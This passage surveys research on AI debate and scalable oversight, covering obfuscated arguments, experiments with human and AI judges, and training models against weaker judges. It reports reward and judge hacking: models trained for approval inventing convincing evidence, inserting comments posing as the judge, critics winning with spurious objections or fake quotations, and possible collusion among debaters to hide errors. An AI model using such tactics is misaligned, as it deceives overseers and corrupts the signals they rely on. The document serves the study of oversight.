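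In one trick, the dishonest debater used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later, depending on what the honest debater had said. Barnes and her colleagues countered this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not heard the rest of the debate. Dishonest debaters also framed the discussion with misleading claims, so the new rules let their opponents shift the argument to which answer looked better, given everything said in that round.

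No rule change stopped what Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument for a wrong answer, with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater might say that the argument was muddled and must have a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that the opponent should then be able to point it out. The judge cannot simply side with the debater who objects, because a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a long argument that is sound.

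Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the error. Checking ten steps raises her chance to 1 in 100, and she must check 500 to have an even chance. If she checks every step but wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones, she will reject about ten sound steps and at most one false one.

Judges in earlier experiments had similar trouble. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2020 work in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The method flagged some invalid arguments, but judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

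The honest debater is not much better than the judge at finding the flaw. She can be certain that the conclusion is false and still consider each step 99.9% likely to be true, because 1,000 steps with a 0.1% chance of error each contain one error on average. Her beliefs are consistent, and she cannot identify which step is wrong.

The same thing can happen in mathematics. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 1,000-digit number is prime. She divides this into many smaller claims, each that no divisor lies in a particular range. Bob can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and for a well-chosen number of this length nobody has a practical way to find one. Bob knows that one of Alice's smaller claims is false but can't say which, and Alice may not know either. Bob could win here by showing the judge his test, but a debater with only a strong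 hunch about a physics argument has no such test to show.

In these cases the assumption behind debate fails, since telling the lie takes less work than refuting it.

### Repairs and what they assume

Theorists have since tried to reduce the work required of honest debaters and judges. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) began with the honest debater's computation. Under the 2018 theorem, a debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to defend the truth. The newer protocols require only a polynomial number, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The debater who argues for the correct answer therefore has the larger expected payoff, which gives developers a reason to train models on this game. The protocols also cover random processes, whereas the 2018 method for debating simulations covered only deterministic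 ones.

In simplified form, one debater writes out the whole computation, the other disputes a step, and the judge looks only at that step. The computation may include occasional human judgments, and a few of these are enough to catch a wrong claim. Zhang and colleagues point out that protocols of this kind treat these judgments as the definition of what is correct. The protocols therefore cannot help when the person judging is mistaken.

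They also require somebody to write the argument out in steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, says this may be impossible. An argument that is short when an AI judges the steps can become too long for even an AI to produce when a person has to judge them. The natural solution is to split the problem into smaller ones and follow only one branch down to something a person can judge. But a debater can then choose the split so that nobody knows which branch contains the error, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

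Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed that problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice can't find the error in her own argument, she can't tell which estimate to attack, so she gains nothing from the error. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as the opponent uses.

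Irving lists stability among these conditions, along with the requirement that Alice knows how to answer correctly about the claims she makes. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely change the probability of its conclusion. Long chains usually fail this test. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true, it is 37% likely when each step is 99.9% likely, and 90% likely when each step is 99.99% likely. Bob is unlikely to be able to estimate probabilities that precisely, so an honest Alice whose only proof is such a chain may lose even though she is right. She does better with an argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence, because its conclusion doesn't depend on any single one.

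This condition rules out some of the arguments that made the problem serious. Shortly before the 2025 protocol came out, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) listed what developers would need, besides debate, to train a model towards the right goal: a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving, a co-author of both works, still said in 2026 that there was no good solution.

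Debate also takes up the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how many bits of a debate the judge must read to reach the right verdict. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The prime debate gives an idea of why, since doubling the range adds only one turn. But the result assumes the debaters play well, so it doesn't help a debater who can't find the flaw.

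Other work removes the second debater. In an interactive proof, a judge questions a single powerful prover and uses random choices to catch false claims. Complexity theorists have known since about 1990 that this method can also decide every problem in PSPACE, though the prover may need enormous computing power. Zhang and colleagues adapt it for a person who questions one language model and may make mistakes while checking. The person accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as one fails.

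One of their examples is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and she checks one at random, she catches a faulty schedule at least 5% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever the model replies, but it is weak. She would need 59 independent random checks to bring the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be easier.

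A better test needs fewer checks. To check whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, she can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes far less work than multiplying the tables. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so five checks catch a wrong product about 97% of the time. Fewer checks also give her fewer chances to make a mistake. If she carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct claim passes all five with a probability of at least 95%. With 59 checks, that minimum falls to 55%.

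The organiser can do this without an epistemic advantage over the model, but she needs to know how likely a check is to miss an error and how often she will carry it out wrongly. Zhang and colleagues take both figures as given. A mathematician can work out how likely a check is to miss an error in a table of numbers, but nobody can do so for a legal opinion or a diagnosis. In the paper's simulations, a second language model did the checking and no people took part. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

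### Yudkowsky and Irving on AI above human level

One question behind a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 was whether any method of this kind can work on AI far more capable than people. The speakers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, and Irving, by then chief scientist of a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a written record of the debate. The speakers began by naming beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far beyond human ability, to be out of reach for current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

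Yudkowsky had given reasons for this kind of pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people cannot tell whether a superhuman system's output will have good consequences by inspecting it. He also expected that setting AI systems against each other would stop working once they could reason about one another well enough to coordinate. Debaters that care only about winning have no reason to cooperate, because debate is a zero-sum game. But they may have a reason if training has given them some other goal that they share. Better debate rules would not remove that danger, since the debaters could follow them and still agree on which errors to leave unmentioned.

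Irving disagrees even though he is not confident in present methods. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody can currently prove that scalable oversight would work even in a toy setting, such as a simple mathematical model of an AI with superhuman intuitions. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he said. He thinks obfuscated arguments could affect any method in which AI helps people supervise AI. The theorems on debate are consistent with this, because nobody has shown that a superhuman system would meet their conditions.

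Irving also thinks existing experiments provide little evidence on the question. Today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours, so the long arguments in which errors are hard to find barely occur yet. He has written that most experiments since Barnes's lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. He expects that as systems pass human level, their behaviour will change in ways that are hard to predict, and he trusts evidence from weaker models less than many researchers at AI companies do.

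Irving hopes that success won't require much precision. If training has to hit an exact target, he expects it to fail. But a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour might correct its remaining faults as it helps to supervise its own training. He also thinks people can design the contest better than they design politics. Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, wrote clauses into state bills that gave him more power, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving said an equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out before the vote.

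Debate handles tricks like Moses's clauses well, because anyone could recognise one once somebody had found it. Irving's example doesn't include a flaw that even a skilled opponent cannot find. Christiano, who worked with Irving on the original proposal and with Barnes on the experiments, is also cautious. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

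## Debates judged by people who do not know the subject

The theorems on debate assume a judge who makes no mistakes. Since 2022, several teams have measured how often human judges do make mistakes. The judges chose between two answers to a question that the debaters knew more about. As in sandwiching experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could score the verdicts.

### Questions about a story the judge has not read

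The first of these experiments used QuALITY, the story comprehension test that Bowman's participants also worked on. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read each story, argue for one of two answers, and support it with up to three quotations. Other people then saw the story and both arguments and had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They were most accurate when they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

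These arguments did not include rebuttals, which might have been the problem. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. When judges had little reason to abstain, they picked the right answer 75% of the time without arguments and 72% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

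In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge had no access to the story being debated. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers to a question about it and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and stop whenever she liked, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

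The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is right half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

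When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

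The later studies compared debate with a different alternative, so they did not overturn the earlier ones. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to well-chosen quotations helps judges, and found that it doesn't. Michael's and Khan's teams found that judges do better with two opposed advocates than with one who misleads them half the time, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the quotations alone.

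### What a hidden text leaves out

In both of the successful experiments, the debaters' main advantage was having read a document that the judge had not. Once a debater quotes the sentence in which a character lies, the judge understands it as well as someone who has read the whole story. An AI that reasons better than the judge cannot give her that ability by quoting text. Even if it shows her every line of a proof, she may be unable to tell whether line 40 follows from line 39. The outsiders who took GPQA could search the whole web, and did badly mostly because they lacked the training to use what they found.

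Genuine quotations, like the pixels in Irving's experiment with digits, also give the judge evidence that neither debater can fake. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with such evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story. They add that a stronger model may know things it can't easily cite.

The judges in these debates about stories also usually started with little or no opinion about which answer was right. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People who oversee medical or legal work usually have some beliefs about it, and a few of those beliefs will be wrong.

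*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. This is a weak test, because a judge can also ignore the debaters and answer alone. Debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering alone when no text was hidden from them. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called the lack of positive results on such questions "a little bit disappointing".

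### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges and used no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror molecules, exascale computing and the 3D printing of organs. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general claim, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer.

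One topic was supersonic aircraft. A participant first said whether such aircraft exist, and her answer showed whether her general belief was true or false. She then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft were never built will find the false statement more natural.

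Next she read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued for the two statements over three rounds of up to 100 words each. The honest side cited Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." She then chose again. The researchers had asked everyone not to use the internet, books or chatbots, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had no evidence that it existed except one debater's claim.

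In the five experiments, 507 people each made one judgment, and the two belief groups were roughly balanced in each experiment. The votes in the table come from a later reanalysis of the same data.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right at the end | Statistically significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
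| Read a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | No |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% | No |
| Voted in threes after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Voted in threes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate corrected more people than it misled. Of the 92 judges who read a debate and answered the same question again, 54 had started with the wrong answer, and 19 of them switched to the right one. Of the 38 who had started with the right answer, 4 switched to the wrong one. Accuracy rose most among people with a false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with a true one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

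In consultancy, 16 of the 80 judges switched to the right answer and 18 switched to the wrong one. Their accuracy afterwards was 48.8%. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, so this result is no evidence that the judges could tell when the consultant was misleading them. Yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after debate.

The debate result is weaker than the gain of 16 points suggests, because these judges started below 50%. After the debate, 53 of the 92 were right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger when it includes the groups that went on to discuss their debates, whose members also answered individually first. Across all three groups, the share of the 324 people who were right rose from 48% before reading a debate to 59% after. Coin tosses would almost never reach 59%,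 so the effect is probably real, although about four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

Suppose a judge who does not know the subject oversees an AI by judging a debate about each answer it proposes, and she is equally accurate whether the answer is right or wrong. If her verdicts are right 57.6% of the time, she accepts 57.6% of the right answers and 42.4% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 15 percentage points. From an AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, she would accept 547 right answers and 21 wrong ones. This lowers the share of errors from 5.0% of all the answers to 3.7% of those she accepts, but she also rejects 403 right answers. A judge with the 88% accuracy of Khan's readers would lower the share to 0.7% and reject 114 right answers.

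An overseer would be right more often if she acted only on verdicts she felt sure of. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from the single-judge and deliberation experiments, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But judges were that confident in only 28% of verdicts, so she would need another way to settle the rest.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After reading about the American ban, for instance, participants said whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so participants may have done no better than guessing.

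The judges in this study lacked facts more than reasoning ability. A web search would settle many of the questions, and no domain expert had checked the statements. The results therefore apply more to an overseer who knows less than the AI than to one who couldn't follow its reasoning.

Debates helped the human judges but did not consistently help the AI judges. When the researchers gave the AI judges no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used AI judges and, according to Carro and colleagues, found that debate helped only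 when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers.

### Juries and voting

An argument that exploits one person's bias may fail on someone else, which is a reason to use several judges. Voting gave the highest final accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues, but the judges never met as a jury. The researchers later sorted participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, the groups went from 33 correct verdicts to 47.

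Much of this follows from how majorities work. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.576, the formula gives 61%, close to the 62.5% that simple majority voting achieved. For p = 0.413, the judges' accuracy before the debate, it gives 37%, so voting makes a group less accurate than its average member when members are wrong more often than right. Voting therefore helps only if debate raises the average judge's accuracy above 50%.

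Larger juries could in principle make up for weak judges. A jury would need about 70 independent judges, each with an accuracy of 57.6%, to produce a correct majority 90% of the time. But jurors who read the same debate are not independent, because a misleading argument reaches all of them and they may already share a false belief. When most members of a trio held the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 86% when most held the true one. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the person choosing the jury cannot tell whether most of its members hold the true belief or the false one.

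Discussion did little to improve accuracy. People who chatted with fellow judges for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. In another group, each person talked with two AIs that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. Both groups ended up much more confident than they had been before the debate.

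Agreement among AI judges can be misleading. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models without that requirement, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. Minority judges with the right answer changed it more often than those with the wrong one. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

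### Claims that people already argue about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debates about COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued each side with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question them.

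Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. In 76 of the consultancies, a judge with mainstream views started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 30 of these (39%), compared with 61% for sceptics in the same position.

Sceptics were 69.0% accurate after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study also provides less evidence about overcoming false beliefs than its design might suggest, because the two groups were almost equally accurate before any AI spoke. A sceptical outlook therefore had little effect on whether people judged these claims correctly. In Carro's experiment, by contrast, people with a false general belief were initially a third as accurate as the other group.

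### Two AIs that try to agree

In all these debates, each side had to defend its answer to the end, even if it was wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the AIs change their answers. The researchers consider hiding a text from the judge a poor substitute for a real gap in ability, because a sophisticated lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. Their method, which draws on human mediation, aims to reduce a dispute to something a weak judge can check.

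Suppose two AIs recommend different doses of a drug for a child. They compare their calculations and find that one read the child's weight as kilograms and the other as pounds. A parent who could never work out the dose can settle this by looking at the scales. Jiang and colleagues call such a point of disagreement the crux.

The two AIs start with their own answers and reasons. In each turn, each AI reads the other's argument, looks for the crux of their disagreement, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict. Unlike in debate, neither AI has a reason to defend an answer it no longer believes.

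Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions from GPQA and two similar collections. On every question, two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were small language models, and no people took part.

| Method | Average accuracy of the AI judges |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers who never interact | 57.0% |
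| Cooperative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

After the debates, these judges did no better than if they had picked one of the two models' answers at random, which would have given 50%. The cooperative method beat debate by about 13 points, but the more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself. An overseer who knew which model that was, for example from its track record, could have done slightly better than the cooperative method by ignoring the discussion and accepting that model's answer.

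The judge also rarely had to settle a disagreement, because both pairs of AIs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. Only 12 discussions ended in disagreement, so the experiment barely tested whether a weak judge can resolve one. When the AIs agreed, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, deferred to them, accepting their answer 605 times out of 607. The gains came from the AIs persuading each other, and when they agreed on a wrong answer, the judge nearly always accepted it. Jiang and colleagues call these outcomes "agreement traps" and warn that they could lead people to rely too much on AI.

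The choice of questions also left out errors that both models shared from the start. The two AIs would not disagree about those errors, so an overseer who waited for a disagreement would never learn of them. The method also assumes honest participants. Jiang and colleagues say that dishonest models would defeat it, and that debate is just as vulnerable.

### How skilled the debaters were

None of these human studies used AI debaters that had been trained to win debates. Rahman's and Carro's teams instructed ordinary chat models to argue for a side, and Khan's team selected the most persuasive of several attempts. Models rewarded for winning across a huge number of debates might learn tactics that no instruction would bring out.

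More skilled debaters could help the judge. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because their arguments for right answers improved more than their arguments for wrong ones. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern with human judges when they compared GPT-4 with the more skilled human debaters. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which a better debater might have found.

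But some of the judges' success depended on clumsy lying. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on it too soon. Such a strategy is also unlikely to turn up in debates about a short story, because an honest debater can reread a few thousand words to look for the passage that exposes the lie. Obfuscated arguments arise where even the honest side can't locate the flaw.

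In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win but used a language model, rather than a person, as the judge. On the harder questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single consultant.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge may matter more than the skill of either side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a study by Engels and colleagues in which weaker models supervised stronger ones in four oversight games, including debate. At a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but the success rate in all four games fell as the supervised model grew stronger.

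## Models trained on the verdicts of a weaker judge

When a judge only accepts or rejects single answers, a few mistakes do limited harm. But the debate proposal also uses her verdicts as the reward for training a model. Training makes the model give more of the kinds of answers she approved, including those that fooled her, so a judge who is right most of the time can still be a poor source of reward.

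Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 92.5% of her verdicts on its answers are correct. Suppose also that the wrong answers she accepts are exactly those that cite a certain theorem, which sounds familiar but does not exist. She would accept 95% of the answers from a model that solved every problem, but all of the answers from a model that solved none and always cited the theorem. Training a model for her approval therefore favours wrong answers that cite the theorem, and once the model gives only those, all her verdicts are wrong.

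Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the model exploits the errors of the judge that scores it.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once an amateur of about first-dan level, noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against much weaker opponents. Go programmers can find this flaw by testing the program against a stronger player, but someone supervising an AI that outperforms everyone has no stronger player to test it against.

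### Training that misled human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as in the debate proposal, developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to get high scores from it.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question about a story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide. In the other task, a model wrote programs for contest problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own test cases. Nobody told the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or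 after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They were no less careful than before, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

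Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. These evaluators had played no part in the training, so tricks that worked on an automatic stand-in for human evaluators also worked on people.

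A later check of the code weakens the study considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the story. The language model saw only its beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the remaining way to raise its reward. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only the version based on chatbot users' preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

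Wen's figures are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a model that has learned to persuade than of how often ordinary training produces such a model. The flawed set-up resembles the position of an overseer who cannot check an answer and must judge it by how it sounds. But missing information may not be enough to cause reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues hid most of the story again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the hacking did not return. Wen's evaluators also lacked time more than ability, so they are imperfect stand-ins for people who could never do the task.

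### AI judges in place of people

The training experiments of 2026 used language models as judges, and no people judged answers in any of the studies described below. The results are relevant to human judges in one respect, which is that if any fixed judge repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, a model trained on its verdicts can find it. The error rates and the particular tricks may not carry over to human judges.

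For example, an AI judge in one of these studies accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31. Most adults would notice that the sum is 41. But people have their own weaknesses, and Wen and colleagues cite research in which human evaluators approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered school mathematics problems with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed, and training rewarded them when a judge approved. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Many of the wrong answers also fooled other judges, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them.

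When the judge had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. But committing to an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem, as is also true for people who judge a case before seeing the AI's output.

### Adding an opponent during training

A judge who can't solve a problem may still get help from a debater who argues against the other debater's answer. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Training in that study did improve it, but the debaters argued for answers the researchers had assigned.

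In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model find its own answers. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

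1. The model writes a solution.
2. In the debate version, the same model, now acting as critic, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge decides eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. If it accepts the answer six times, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

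| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the answer key, although that is only two percentage points. More importantly, the critic kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas without it accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Developers who lack an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they would not know when to stop training.

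Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Having the solver write short numbered steps, which made its work easier to follow, did not make up for the lack of a critic. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

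The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Even with limits, it learned to quibble over the wording of problems, although its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrain the players. But a word limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, which is the kind a weak judge most needs help with.

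Another experiment used a judge closer to one who can't do the mathematics. The researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its responses to under fifty words. The solver learned to fool this judge faster, and the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply to the critique, its accuracy rose almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Debate can therefore make up for some weakness in a judge, at least in mathematics.

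When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for labelling solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade. If human judges are equally hard to persuade, an AI could correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to get a person to reject it.

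### When answers improve and verdicts get worse

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

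A solver's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If spurious objections lead the judge to score every attempt lower, the solver can still improve as long as right answers score somewhat higher than wrong ones. An overseer who relied on the same judge to approve finished work would fare worse, because the judge would reject many right answers.

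Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues summarise, imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts, and found that optimising the critic added little. But in Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using none.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents this. Instead of having people judge answers, they have them design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the method. Auditing was possible in their experiment because the answers were known. For work without known answers, they suggest using a more powerful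 AI judge in place of the answer key.

### Judges who check the critic and judges who repeat it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the verdicts before any model is trained on them. Five AI judges marked stronger models' answers to programming problems or visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic raised three judges' scores by 7 to 16 points and made no significant difference to the other two. The scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

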